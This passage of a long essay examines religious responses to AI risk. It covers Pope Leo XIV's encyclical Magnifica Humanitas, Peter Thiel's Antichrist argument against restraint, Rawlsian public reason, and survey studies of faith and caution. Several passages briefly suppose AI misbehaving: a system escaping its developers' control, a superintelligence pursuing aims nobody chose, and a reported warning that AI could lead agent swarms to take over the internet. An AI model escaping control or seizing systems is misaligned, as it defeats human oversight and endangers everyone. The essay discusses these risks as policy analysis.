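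A day after the release, Moore and Kim joined other Christian and Jewish leaders at a summit in Rome, according to Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*. The participants signed a joint statement on ethics and AI. The Jewish signers included Micah Goodman of the Shalom Hartman Institute and Rabbi David Bashevkin. Keeping AI under human control is a wider aim than prohibiting superintelligence, because it also covers ordinary systems, such as one that refuses somebody a loan. But it is a weaker constraint on frontier AI companies, since they can say they intend to keep control.

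### The argument of *Magnifica Humanitas*

Pope Leo XIV made AI the subject of his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), which contrasts two building projects from the Bible. At Babel, people try to build a tower to heaven and make a name for themselves. They have "a single language, a single technology, a single direction", and they leave God out. The project ends in confusion. In the book of Nehemiah, Nehemiah sets out to rebuild the ruined walls of Jerusalem. He prays, inspects the damage, gives each family a section to rebuild and listens to their concerns. Leo asks which of these projects AI development resembles.

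In Nehemiah 4, the people also combine trust with precaution by praying and posting a guard day and night. But the two stories are mainly about who takes part and for what purpose. A community could share the work fairly, honour God and still build something dangerous. The men who rebuilt Jerusalem knew how walls work, whereas Leo says people lack this kind of knowledge about AI.

His case for restraint runs through several chapters. In outline:

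1. Everyone, including the developers, has only a limited understanding of how AI systems work. Developers "cultivate" the systems more than they build them, and much of what goes on inside remains unknown (paragraph 98).
2. Every system embodies choices about what to measure and what to ignore, so it is never morally neutral (104).
3. The technology is growing faster than the laws, safeguards and institutions that could govern it (106).
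4. Companies and states are racing one another for commercial and political dominance (110).
5. If nobody intervenes, those who control the data and computing power will set the rules for everyone else (106–107).
6. People should therefore sometimes adopt AI more slowly, and governments must be able to slow things down (106–107).

An atheist could accept every step of this argument, but Leo XIV adds religious reasons elsewhere. He tells developers that innovation can be a way of sharing in God's work of creation, so they are responsible for what they make. He also argues that people mature through their limits, including illness and failure, and he distrusts those who hope to escape the human condition through technology. Someone can reject that view of suffering and still want companies to slow down, because the steps about ignorance and haste do not depend on it.

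Leo calls slowing down an exercise of "responsible care for the human family" and says it does not mean opposing progress. He relies on prudence in Aquinas's sense, but does not say how much people should slow down or what evidence would justify speeding up again.

In his encyclical, Pope Leo XIV asks people to "disarm" AI, which he says means freeing it from a mentality of armed competition, including "a race for ever more powerful algorithms and larger datasets". He also wants to free the technology from monopolies and open it to debate. He presented the encyclical in person on 25 May with Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and compared disarming AI with nuclear disarmament (Leo XIV, 2026, *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV*).

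The comparison with nuclear disarmament fits the race to develop AI, because each competitor may want everyone to slow down but be afraid to slow down alone. Nuclear states ask for inspection and matching cuts for the same reason. The comparison fits less well with giving more people access to AI. A state that wants nuclear disarmament keeps bomb designs secret and would not share its warheads to break a monopoly on them. If an AI system could help a small group make a new disease, as Bill Joy feared the technologies he wrote about could, wider access would spread the danger. Leo wants both wide access and disarmament, but he doesn't explain which should apply to a system that is both useful and dangerous.

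Leo XIV says that people may not entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems. He says that investigators must be able to reconstruct how people reached a decision in war, and that states need a shared international framework to curb the technological arms race. He also warns researchers who look only at their own field that they may be unknowingly cooperating with projects that lead to violence.

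He does not support leaving the matter to God. Writing about war, he says that Christians do not consider the present a predetermined fate, and that grace "does not magically eliminate conflict". He describes thinking that the problems are too big for us as a polite form of resignation.

### Adopting AI and developing it

In paragraph 106, Leo asks for "a slower pace in adopting AI", which is different from a slower pace in developing it. Suppose that every hospital, bank and school waited two years before using the newest systems, while laboratories went on training stronger ones. Patients would be safer from faulty diagnoses, but the delay would not protect anyone if a system escaped its developers' control inside the laboratory. Slower adoption could reduce that danger only indirectly, by leaving the companies with less money to spend on the next system.

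Leo goes further in the following paragraph, where he wants politics to be capable of "slowing things down when everything is accelerating" and does not limit this to adoption. His objection to the race for more powerful algorithms is plainly about development. Together, these passages support slower development, but unlike the signers of the superintelligence statement, Leo never asks anyone to stop building a particular kind of system.

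| Stage | Future of Life Institute | Leo XIV |
|---|---|---|
| Developing more capable systems | Prohibit superintelligence until both conditions are met | End the race for dominance, with no stated limit on capability |
| Adopting systems in society | No restriction | A slower pace at times, with independent oversight |
| Using systems in war | No restriction | Human control over every lethal decision |

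A government that followed only the statement could still let an ordinary AI system choose whom to bomb. One that followed only the encyclical could still let a company build a superintelligent machine, as long as the company was accountable and not racing anyone.

### The complaint that Leo left out superintelligence

*Transformer*, a publication about AI policy, and the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström criticised the encyclical for leaving out the risk from superintelligence, a system more capable than people at almost everything. Such a system might pursue aims that nobody had chosen, and people might be unable to stop it.

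In the AI chapter's paragraphs on the technology and its governance (97 to 111), Leo XIV discusses energy use, false objectivity, unfair decisions, monopolies and data, but not human extinction. He comes closest when he says that disarming AI means preventing it from dominating humanity, though even there he is thinking mainly of the people who own it. The weapons he describes as capable of destroying all of humanity are nuclear.

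The gap is clearest in Leo XIV's treatment of "alignment", the attempt to make AI systems act on human values. He objects that making AI more moral is not enough when only a handful of people decide what counts as moral. This is a fair objection to a company that succeeds in giving its system values without consulting anyone, but the critics worry that the company will fail to give it those values. A machine that follows no human values would be dangerous even if a whole nation had voted on the values it was supposed to have. Leo does say, in the passage on weapons, that it is important to instil values and sound judgment in AI systems as far as possible, but he never considers what would happen if this went wrong in a very powerful system.

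Leo's defenders can reasonably reply that he does not intend a comprehensive treatment and points to existing work, including work within the Church, and that *Antiqua et nova* had already named the existential risk. He warns that any statement about AI may soon be out of date, which is a reason for a pope to write about principles. Much of what he recommends would also reduce the risk from superintelligence. A slower race would give safety researchers more time, and independent overseers might notice a dangerous system before its makers admitted to it. People who fear superintelligence have not treated him as an opponent. Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican’s ‘strong moral leadership’ on AI* reported that the physicist Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, praised the Vatican's leadership on AI.

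The critics still have the stronger argument about what the text contains. Someone who reads only the encyclical would learn that AI may be unjust, addictive and warlike, but not that some of its makers think it could end human life. This omission also lets Leo recommend open access without asking whether some systems should exist at all.

### Leo's remarks in the autumn of 2026

A few months later, on 24 September, Leo spoke more directly about the larger danger when he renewed his warnings about AI at a Vatican meeting. The News International's *Pope Leo warns of AI apocalypse, urges strict global ethics oversight* (2026) reported that the Vatican was calling for binding international guardrails.

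Four days later, on the flight home from France, a reporter asked Pope Leo what the United States and China should do to keep AI from posing catastrophic risks. President Trump had called fears of AI going rogue a "hoax". According to Winfield's *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'*, Leo answered that the experts' concerns were not "fake news" and that people could not "sit back and pretend nothing is going to happen". He also said that he was not in panic mode and slept at night. The Dialog's *Pope Leo says AI concerns are real* (2026) reports both his concern and his calm. He was calm even though nobody has finished testing safeguards against these risks.

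By then several AI companies had themselves asked for a slowdown so that safety measures could catch up. Winfield cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. Leo rejected the suggestion that such warnings were only a way to gain financial or other benefits. He was right that a motive does not make a warning false. Companies may well profit from rules that burden their rivals, but scientists with nothing to sell have given similar warnings, and people can check a forecast that has a date. If the year passes without such a takeover, they will still have to find out why, since a warning can go unfulfilled because people heeded it, as Nineveh heeded Jonah's.

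The companies' requests also fit the encyclical's account of the race. A chief executive who thinks everyone is moving too fast, but keeps going because the others do, needs somebody outside the race to slow it down. Leo had given that job to politics. Winfield writes that Leo called for a slowdown of the technology in the encyclical, which is a fair summary of the whole argument, though paragraph 106 alone doesn't go that far.

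On 30 October he addressed a meeting that the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics body, had organised with the Future of Life Institute. Tegmark attended, as did the computer scientist Stuart Russell, another signer of the superintelligence statement. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* lists what Leo asked them to consider:

- The future of AI is "not pre-determined".
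- Machines are tools, not persons.
- People must never delegate certain decisions to machines.
- Intelligent technologies must serve the common good.
- The ethical principles are largely known, and what is missing is institutions that can put them into practice.

The American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was in the room when Leo spoke, and *Report from the Vatican* (Marcus, 2026) quotes the first consideration at greater length. Leo said that because people make AI, they have the responsibility to "guide, change and, when necessary, reject its applications". He was addressing those who treat AI as a race that somebody is bound to win. His point also counters the lazy argument that our actions can't change what will happen, which technologists can make as easily as believers. Superintelligence will come only if people build it, so someone who says it is coming whatever anyone does makes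 the same mistake as a sick man who thinks that calling a doctor can't affect whether he recovers.

Leo spoke of rejecting "applications", which normally means uses. A government can reject the use of AI to choose targets and still pay for the research behind it. None of the five considerations calls for prohibiting superintelligence, although the meeting's co-organiser had been campaigning for a prohibition for a year.

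Leo's remark about tools has a practical purpose. Some people propose giving AI systems legal personhood, and he fears that anyone a system harmed would then have to seek justice from a "faceless entity" while the people responsible avoided blame. That is a good reason to keep the makers liable, but it does not show that a machine will behave like a tool. The researchers whom the Vatican quoted in 2025 were worried about systems that, unlike a hammer, might act on plans of their own.

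Leo considered the lack of institutions the "most urgent" problem. Newsday's *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026) reports that he asked for shared standards, independent oversight and clear ways to challenge decisions and repair harm. Such institutions could supply the act of command that humanity lacks on Aquinas's account of prudence. Leo did not say which body should take on this role or how it would deal with a state that refused to obey.

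### Other religious bodies

Most religious statements on AI have dealt with fairness, responsibility and weapons. The most widely supported is the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which the Pontifical Academy for Life launched in 2020 with Microsoft, IBM and others. Its six principles are transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Jewish and Muslim leaders, including a representative of Israel's Chief Rabbinate and Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah of the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, signed it in January 2023. According to the Holy See's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024), the organisers of a July 2024 meeting in Hiroshima counted eleven world religions, including Buddhism and other Eastern faiths, and sixteen new signatories.

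None of the six principles is about human extinction, though Hiroshima is an obvious place to think about it. A company that took reliability and security seriously would still reduce some of the risk, but it could satisfy all six principles with its current system without saying anything about the one it plans to build next.

Southern Baptists came closer to the subject in 2019, when their convention's public-policy commission published an evangelical statement of principles on AI. The signers expected AI to far surpass many human abilities, but said they did not fear the future, because nothing people create could thwart God's plan to redeem creation, or supplant human beings as bearers of his image. This version of the argument from God's purpose has the same ambiguity. The signers may have meant that no machine could ever have the dignity of a human being, a claim about worth that could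 be true even if a machine killed everyone. Or they may have been predicting that machines will never take humanity's place on earth, and a developer who believed that would have one less reason to be careful. In 2023 the whole convention passed a resolution calling for the utmost care in developing and using AI, so the members did not think confidence in God made caution unnecessary.

In 2019, Conservative Judaism's law committee approved an opinion by Rabbi Daniel Nevins on who is responsible when an autonomous machine does harm and whether a machine could carry out religious duties. Legal rules about responsibility are useful only if people survive the harm to enforce them. For Muslim countries, an intergovernmental organisation and the Saudi data authority issued the Riyadh Charter on AI in 2024, which sets out ethical principles but comes from officials more than from scholars of Islamic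 law. Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist lay movement that began in Japan, has campaigned for a treaty against autonomous weapons. Like the Vatican, it argues that a machine should not decide to kill a person. The World Council of Churches, to which many Orthodox churches belong, called on governments in 2023 to regulate AI quickly.

These differences reflect priorities as well as knowledge. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May on a roundtable between religious leaders and AI companies that was meant to produce common principles. "Religious communities see priorities differently," said Rabbi Diana Gerson of the New York Board of Rabbis, who took part. A church whose members are losing their jobs may reasonably start with unemployment. The newspaper found Anthropic the most assertive company in courting religious leaders, and the company had sought their help with the document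 that describes how its model Claude should behave. Such meetings let clergy influence AI companies directly, but they also give the companies some say in what the clergy discuss, so the discussion is more likely to be about how AI should behave than whether to build it.

### Peter Thiel's argument against restraint

The investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and of the data-analysis company Palantir, uses the Bible to argue that people should fear restraint. He set out the argument in an interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in June 2025 and in four lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco that autumn. The Antichrist, in Christian tradition, is a deceiver who gains power over the world shortly before Christ returns. The argument runs roughly as follows:

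1. Nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI really could destroy humanity.
2. People who are frightened of this will demand a power that can stop dangerous work everywhere.
3. Only a world government could do that.
4. A world government would have no rivals and nobody could escape it, so it could become a permanent tyranny, which is the kind of rule the Bible expects from the Antichrist.
5. People should therefore fear the proposed cure at least as much as the disease, and should keep technology moving.

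Thiel told Douthat that the Antichrist would take over by talking about Armageddon nonstop. In his lectures, he named the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as examples of this type.

Unlike Shimkus, Thiel does not claim that God will prevent a catastrophe. People who study existential risk also take seriously the permanent tyranny he fears, and some of them have made his second and third steps plausible. Nick Bostrom argued in 2019 that if a technology let small groups destroy civilisation, preventing this might require worldwide surveillance and very effective global government.

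The weak point in Thiel's argument is the claim that only a world government would work. International inspectors have checked nuclear plants for decades without governing the countries they visit. Training the most capable AI systems takes huge data centres and chips that very few companies can make, so inspectors could watch those and leave everyone else alone. Thiel could answer that as computing gets cheaper, inspectors would have to watch more and more people. That is a serious reply, and a reason to agree on limits while this training is still easy to see.

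Suppose, using invented numbers, that unrestrained development carries a 5 percent chance of extinction this century and a 1 percent chance of permanent tyranny. A treaty with inspections changes these to 3 and 1.5 percent, and a world government with total surveillance changes them to 1 and 8 percent. The combined risk is then 6 percent without restraint, 4.5 percent with the treaty and 9 percent under the world government. On these figures, Thiel is right about the world government and wrong about restraint. Different figures could reverse the order, so the answer depends on estimates that are not in the Bible.

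His use of scripture can also be challenged. He takes the Antichrist's slogan, "peace and safety", from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. In that passage, sudden destruction comes upon complacent people who are saying those words, and Paul tells his readers to stay awake. The verse applies at least as well to someone who calls a danger a hoax. In the second letter, something is holding back the "man of lawlessness". Early Christians such as Tertullian thought it was the Roman Empire, which would mean that a strong government delayed the Antichrist.

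Douthat raised a more personal difficulty, that the Antichrist would find the military and surveillance technology Thiel invests in very useful. A tyrant could also come to power by winning the AI race, without any help from people who want to slow it. Leo has this danger in mind when he writes about Babel. He and Thiel both fear a single power that nobody can resist, but Leo expects it to come from the companies and states that control the technology. In October he proposed international institutions whose decisions people can examine and challenge. Thiel has good reason to ask what would keep those institutions honest, and Leo has not yet answered that question.

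### Artificial intelligence as a sign of the end

Other Christians see AI in biblical prophecy. In Revelation 13, a beast rules the world. A second beast makes an image of it that can speak, orders the death of anyone who will not worship the image, and bars anyone without a mark from buying or selling. Some preachers identify the talking image with AI and the mark with digital payments. The Oxford mathematician John Lennox discusses the chapter more cautiously in *2084* (2020), a book about AI and the future of humanity. In a television interview at Orthodox Christmas in 2019, Patriarch Kirill of Moscow warned that smartphones and the data they collect could prepare the way for the Antichrist, whom he described as a person at the head of the worldwide web who controls the whole human race.

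Attempts to match new technologies to the prophecies in Revelation have a poor record. Preachers have identified the mark of the beast with Social Security numbers, credit cards, bar codes and implanted microchips, and each time ordinary life went on. A talking machine does resemble Revelation's speaking image of the beast more closely than a bar code resembles the mark. The Holy See's *Antiqua et nova* cites the verse about that image when it observes that AI, unlike the idols of the Psalms, can speak or seem to. It uses the verse to explain why people might be tempted to worship a machine, and this explanation doesn't depend on any belief about when the world will end.

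Some readers who take the chapter as a forecast may conclude that nobody can stop what God has foretold. Others may refuse to use AI, as the faithful in Revelation refuse the mark. Refusal may protect a believer's conscience, but it doesn't affect what a laboratory builds. The chapter also describes a tyrant ruling a populated world, so readers who expect it to come true have more reason to fear surveillance than extinction. They may come close to Thiel's position and oppose inspectors who could prevent an accident.

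## Religious reasons in public decisions, and the evidence on belief and caution

If an inspector shuts down a laboratory under a rule that rests on Aquinas or the book of Revelation, a scientist of another religion or none could fairly ask why she should obey it. Philosophers have long argued about whether religious reasons may support laws that bind everyone. Surveys and experiments give some evidence on a separate question, whether religious belief makes people more cautious.

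### Public reason

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls assumed that free people will always disagree about religion and how to live. The state enforces its laws in the name of all its citizens, so he thought that anyone who makes those laws should be able to defend them with reasons that citizens of different beliefs could reasonably accept. He called this public reason. It applies to what judges, officials and candidates say about basic rights and justice, and to how citizens vote on them, but not to sermons.

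In a 1997 essay, Rawls loosened the requirement. Believers could bring religious reasons into political debate at any time, provided that "in due course" somebody gave public reasons strong enough to support the same measure. He did not say how soon. A bishop could tell a parliament that nobody may build a machine that might kill everyone, because human life belongs to God. The bishop or his allies would later have to add a public reason, such as that the machine endangers people who never agreed to the risk.

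Most religious appeals for restraint pass this test easily. The three American religious leaders who wrote to President Carter in 1980 asked who would control genetic engineering and who would bear the harm, which people of any faith or none can ask. Some arguments against restraint have more difficulty meeting Rawls's requirement. If a legislator votes against a safety law only because of God's promise to Noah, the people in danger can accept his reason only if they share his reading of Genesis.

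In *Religion in the Public Square*, a 1997 debate with Robert Audi, the American philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff objected that the requirement burdens believers unfairly. Many of them think their religion requires them to base their decisions about justice on their faith. If they have to find other reasons before they vote, they can't live by that faith in an important part of their lives, whereas secular citizens seldom have to set their deepest convictions aside. Wolterstorff also doubted that citizens share enough premises to settle hard political questions. He thought people show respect by listening to one another's actual reasons, as long as they argue civilly, keep to the constitution and aim at justice for everyone.

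The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas accepted part of this objection. In *Religion in the Public Sphere* (2006), he proposed that ordinary citizens may argue in purely religious terms, even if they can't think of secular ones, but that parliaments, courts and ministries may act only on reasons given in language accessible to everyone. Citizens therefore have to translate religious arguments before these institutions can act on them, and Habermas wanted unbelievers to help because a religious argument may contain an insight they have missed.

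Habermas had tried this himself in a speech in October 2001. In Genesis, God creates human beings and leaves them free, which is possible because God is not one of them. A person who designed another person's genes would take a creator's role over an equal, and Habermas thought this could damage the freedom that equals owe each other. An atheist can follow that argument and disagree with it on its merits.

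Wolterstorff seems right that believers may argue and vote on religious grounds. But rules on dangerous technology usually have to bind rival countries too, and the Chinese government, for example, will not slow its research because of a verse in Genesis. So believers who want such rules have a practical reason to argue for them in secular terms, even if they have no moral duty to do so.

### Translating Riedener's argument

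Riedener thinks his case for preventing extinction does not depend on God. He says the arguments from natural law and humility are basically a kind of perfectionism, the view that human beings ought to fulfil their proper role within its limits. In his view, the argument about God's image reduces to a claim about humanity's special value.

The special value of humanity is the easiest argument to translate into secular terms, because most people already believe that it would matter if everyone were gone. The argument from humility can also be translated, but without the claim that people are usurping a power over life and death that God has reserved, it keeps only the warning that people overestimate their control over what they build.

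The natural law argument is harder to make without God. An atheist who thinks evolution produced the inclination to raise children can reply that evolution also made people aggressive, and that neither fact establishes what anyone should do. Riedener describes the secular version as the idea that whatever structures the universe is "somehow commanding for us". He does not explain how it could command anyone, which Aquinas explained by appealing to God.

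Even a successful translation into secular terms would not satisfy Rawls, who distinguished secular reasons from public ones. Citizens disagree about human perfection much as they disagree about God, and Rawls rejected perfectionism as a basis for law. Plainer reasons include every citizen's interest in not dying in a man-made disaster and the orderly reproduction of society over time, which Rawls counted among the values that a state may pursue. These reasons support most of the safety measures Riedener wants, but they give much weaker support to his larger claim that extinction would be a total moral failure of the species.

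The translated argument also loses authority. For Aquinas, a careless engineer answers to God even if nobody else finds out what she did or nobody survives to blame her. In the secular version, she has still done wrong in such cases, but nobody will hold her to account.

Translating a religious argument into secular terms may also lose a motive for sacrifice. Someone who believes that God asks her to give up a profitable line of research, and will make up for whatever she loses, has a reason to do it that an unbeliever lacks. Habermas admitted a loss of this kind in his 2001 speech. He said something was lost when people stopped speaking of sin and spoke only of guilt, because they still wished they could undo the harm done to the dead but no longer had anyone to ask for it. But whether believers actually sacrifice more for distant generations is a factual question that a persuasive translation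 can't settle.

### The charge of selective quotation

Critics can also say that people who quote a tradition decide first and then look for texts that agree with them. Riedener's use of Aquinas gives this criticism some support. He keeps Aquinas's idea of natural law but suggests that Christians can drop the conclusion that sex is wrong whenever the couple know it can't produce a child. He keeps the idea that human beings have special value but hopes Christians will reject Aquinas's view that killing another person's ox wrongs at most the owner. He also keeps the ban on deciding who lives and dies, although Aquinas allowed the death penalty.

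Riedener replies that Aquinas's general ideas count against extinction on any plausible reading. Christians who disagree about contraception can still agree that the natural law does not permit the species to wipe itself out. This is a fair answer, because his argument does not depend on the parts he drops. But if modern readers decide which of Aquinas's conclusions are plausible, they rely on their own judgment as well as his, and cannot claim his full authority for the result.

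Every tradition discussed here also has texts that favour boldness. In Genesis, God tells people to subdue the earth. Ecclesiastes warns that a farmer who keeps watching the wind will never sow. In the parable of the talents, a master rewards two servants who traded with his money and punishes the one who buried it out of fear. The Qur'an (45:13) says that God has made everything in the heavens and on earth serve human beings. Xunzi asked why people should admire Heaven instead of managing and using what it produces.

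A collection of cautious verses proves very little by itself. A text is more relevant if it deals with the same kind of choice as the one in dispute. Both servants who trade in the parable of the talents make a profit, so it offers no guidance about a gamble that could ruin the whole estate, and a farmer who sows in bad weather risks only one harvest. The law of the parapet is more relevant because it concerns an owner who puts other people in danger of death. A rule also carries more weight if a community applied it to ordinary cases long before the present dispute, as the rabbis did with dangerous places, because nobody can have invented it to win an argument about nuclear weapons or AI.

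### Who expects extinction?

Bruce Tonn of the University of Tennessee surveyed almost 600 people online for *Beliefs about Human Extinction* (2009), and 45 percent believed that humans would become extinct. Many of them thought it could happen within 500 to 1,000 years, while others thought it would take 5,000 years or more. In a logistic regression that held other traits constant, secular people were more likely than Protestants to expect extinction. Older people, people who thought more about the future, and people who believed that humans have little control over the future were also more likely to expect it.

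This fits the argument from the Second Coming. Torres treats it as confirmation that religious people will worry less about nuclear war and similar dangers, but the survey does not support so strong a conclusion. A Christian who rules out extinction may still dread a war that kills billions. An astronomer who expects the dying sun to end humanity would count as a believer in extinction, but might not be worried at all about this century. People who think humans have no control over the future were more likely to expect the worst, but they may also see the least point in precautions. A web survey of that size is also weak evidence about any country's population.

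### The Second Coming and climate policy

In *End-Times Theology, the Shadow of the Future, and Public Resistance*, Barker and Bearce (2013) found that American believers in end-times theology were less likely than other Americans to support policies against global warming. They theorized that people who expect history to end soon have less reason to pay for emissions cuts, which cost money now and bring most of their benefits much later. According to Religion Dispatches' *Does End Time Belief Really Cause Climate Change Apathy*, they calculated that belief in the Second Coming lowered by more than 12 percent the probability of "strongly agreeing" that the government should act.

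*Is Belief in the Second Coming of Christ Bad for Creation*, an article at Religion & Liberty Online, called it absurd to conclude that such believers don't care about future generations. The figure doesn't show that, since someone who agreed, but not strongly, that the government should act would count towards the drop.

The larger difficulty is party loyalty. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Belief in Biblical End-Times Stifling US Climate Change Action* (2013) quotes Barker and Bearce's finding that 76 percent of the Republicans in their 2006 sample believed in the Second Coming. Dislike of regulation and other reasons unrelated to the Bible also made Republicans less likely to support climate policy. Researchers can adjust for party statistically, but if somebody's church, friends and favourite radio station all promote the same view, a survey taken at one time can't show which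 of them she is following.

The theory also depends on when people expect Christ to return. A Catholic who believes he will return in a million years has no shorter horizon than an atheist. Torres cites a 2010 poll in which 41 percent of Americans, and 58 percent of white evangelicals, thought Jesus would probably or definitely return by 2050. The theory applies to people who hold this belief. Many Muslims expect the Mahdi, a redeemer who comes at the end of time, to arrive in their lifetimes. In a 2012 poll, 68 percent of Turkish Muslims said so, as did 72 percent of Iraqi and 83 percent of Afghan Muslims. If short horizons do weaken support for costly precautions, the effect should also appear in these countries, where American party loyalties cannot explain it.

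### Belief that God is in control

Few people openly say that God makes precautions unnecessary. In a 2016 American survey that Torres reports, 15 percent said God controls the climate, and 11 percent said there was no need to worry about climate change because the end was near. These answers were most common among evangelicals and conservative Republicans, so party is hard to separate from belief here too.

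People can also accept religious and scientific explanations at the same time. In a 2014 American survey, 77 percent of evangelical Protestants attributed natural disasters to the biblical end times and 49 percent attributed them to climate change. These figures add up to 126 percent, so at least 26 percent accepted both explanations.

A British study from the same year compared Christians, Muslims and people with no religion. Torres quotes its finding that both religious groups felt little urgency about climate change because of "beliefs in an afterlife and divine intervention". The Muslims also believed that God commanded them to look after nature. They were more opposed than the Christians to capturing carbon dioxide and storing it underground, which they thought would upset nature's balance. So people who were less worried about a danger could still be more suspicious of a technical remedy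 for it.

The psychologist Kimin Eom and colleagues described a similar conflict in *Religion, environmental guilt, and pro-environmental support* (2021). Belief in stewardship was associated with more guilt about the environment and more support for protecting it, while belief in a controlling God was associated with less of both. These are correlations, but they may explain why studies that measure only how religious someone is, and not what they believe about God, often find weak or inconsistent results.

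The link between religion and caution also depends on the technology. In 2016, Pew asked Americans about editing babies' genes, implanting chips in the brain and transfusing synthetic blood to improve healthy people. The most religious were the most likely to say that all three would be meddling with nature. This doesn't fit a general rule that faith in God makes people relaxed about the future. Religious Americans seem warier than others of changing human beings but less worried about changing the climate.

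### Did *Laudato Si'* change anyone's mind?

Pope Francis published *Laudato Si'*, his encyclical on the environment, on 18 June 2015, and researchers quickly began to measure its effect. American Catholics were already divided by party on climate change, so conservatives would now have to disagree with either their party or the pope. In a Pew survey before the encyclical's release, 62 percent of Catholic Democrats believed that human activity was changing the climate, but only 24 percent of Catholic Republicans did.

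Nan Li and colleagues, in *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics* (2016), interviewed 2,755 people by telephone, about half in the week before the encyclical's release and half two weeks after it. They deliberately included extra Catholics. After the release, only 29 percent had heard of the encyclical. Liberals who had heard of it were more concerned about climate change than liberals who had not, while conservatives who had heard of it were less concerned than conservatives who had not. The pattern was the same among Catholics. Conservative Catholics who knew of the encyclical also considered Francis less credible on climate change than those who didn't, perhaps to resolve the conflict between their politics and the pope's position.

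The encyclical may not have caused this apparent backlash. People with strong political views follow the news more closely, so they would be more likely to hear of an encyclical and to hold extreme opinions about the climate already. Li and colleagues could check this with 602 people they had interviewed both before and after the encyclical. Among the 175 who learned of it between the two interviews, opinion on climate change did not become significantly more polarised, though conservatives still tended to lower their view of the pope's credibility. The sample was small enough that it could have missed a modest effect, and the differences were slight even in the full survey.

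The Annenberg Public Policy Center, where several of these researchers worked, reported in 2017 that Catholics who knew of the encyclical found Francis no more or less credible on the issue than Catholics who did not. A rise in his credibility among liberals and a fall among conservatives could cancel out in that average.

Researchers at Yale and George Mason universities were more optimistic. Commonweal reports that they questioned the same 905 Americans in the spring of 2015 and again in October, and found that people, especially Catholics, had become more concerned about global warming, which they called "the Francis Effect". But the rise could have had other causes, because many things happened in those months, including Francis's visit to the United States in September.

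Schonfeld and Winter-Levy (2020), in *Factual or Moral Persuasion in the United States*, tried to deal with this problem using panel data from March and October 2015, probably from the same survey. They compared Catholics who attended Mass at least weekly with everyone else. An event that made all Americans more worried should have changed both groups equally, but these Catholics moved further towards thinking that Congress, the president, companies and citizens should do more. This is the best evidence that the pope changed opinion on policy, although it assumes that nothing else in those months affected practising Catholics in particular.

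Their other results are weaker. Weekly churchgoers also became more likely to call global warming a religious issue, and churchgoers who had doubted that the climate was warming became more certain that it was. If there were no real effect, differences that large would turn up by chance about 7 and 8 times in 100, respectively, and researchers usually require fewer than 5. Schonfeld and Winter-Levy also found that Catholics who became surer that the planet was warming became more supportive of action, while seeing it as a religious issue made much less difference.

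If that result holds up, a religious leader who wants restraint may achieve more by telling followers that a danger is real than by telling them that God cares about it. That would weaken the view that religion contributes mainly by motivating people. But the result is only a correlation between two changes in the same people. Someone who came to support climate action for other reasons might have grown more confident in the science afterwards.

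An experiment can separate cause from correlation more cleanly. Jacobs, in *The Lasting Effects of Pope Francis’ Climate Change Edict*, describes one in which briefly seeing a photograph of Francis made people more likely to regard climate change as a moral issue. But a photograph is a very slight exposure to the pope's influence, and people can regard something as a moral issue without giving anything up.

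Landrum and Vasquez reviewed this work in 2020 and found strong evidence that liberals and conservatives responded differently. They also found small and perhaps temporary increases in concern overall. Little of that increase was visible by 2023. The Evangelist's *Poll* (2023) reports new Pew data in which American Catholics were no more likely than other Americans to call climate change a serious problem. Before the encyclical, they had also been about as likely as other Americans to believe in climate change. It is more likely that Francis influenced a minority of practising Catholics for a while than that he influenced everyone equally.

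### Religion and attitudes to artificial intelligence

Recent surveys of churchgoers have mostly covered AI in religious life. Christianity Daily's *3 in 5 Churchgoers Concerned About AI’s Impact on Christianity* reports that 61 percent of 1,200 American Protestant churchgoers surveyed in September 2025 were concerned about how AI might affect their religion, including 67 percent of evangelicals and 55 percent of the others. The research firm Barna surveyed 1,514 adults that November and 442 pastors in December. According to Christian Daily's *Most pastors, practicing Christians worry about AI replacing God*, most of the pastors and practising Christians worried about AI replacing God but continued to use it. These figures don't measure concern about extinction, since a person can worry about AI's effect on religion without having any opinion on whether AI could kill everyone.

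*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which comes closer to the question of restraint, surveyed AI researchers and members of the public about possible AI systems that have experiences of their own. More religious members of the public were more likely to support regulating or banning such systems, while more religious AI researchers were more likely to want governments to encourage them. The analysis controlled for age, gender, political orientation and use of AI, so party loyalty is a less likely explanation than in the climate studies. Religious people who choose a career in AI may differ from religious people in general, or may interpret the same faith differently.

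Religious feeling can make people trust machines more. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) cites Karatas and Cutright (2023), who found that people thinking about God were more willing to accept recommendations from AI systems. They attributed this to God's greatness reminding people how small and fallible they are, which makes human advice look less superior to a machine's. This might surprise moralists who recommend humility as a protection against dangerous technology, since someone who distrusts human judgment can conclude either that people should build less or that they should let the machine decide.

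No study seems to have measured opinion on AI before and after Pope Leo's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, which appeared on 25 May 2026. In an Economist/YouGov survey that began four days later, reported in Scanlon's *Poll*, 65 percent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, and 61 percent agreed with Leo that aspects of AI can be used for good as long as human dignity is protected. Few people would disagree with Leo's statement, and many presumably already thought AI was moving too fast before the encyclical appeared.

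The other evidence of influence is testimony. Flores (2026), in *Pope Leo XIV’s Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill*, reports that Catholics who work on public policy see the encyclical's influence in congressional discussions about protecting children online and regulating work. Their work gives them knowledge of these discussions, but they also want the encyclical to matter. Neither of the two subjects is a danger to human survival.

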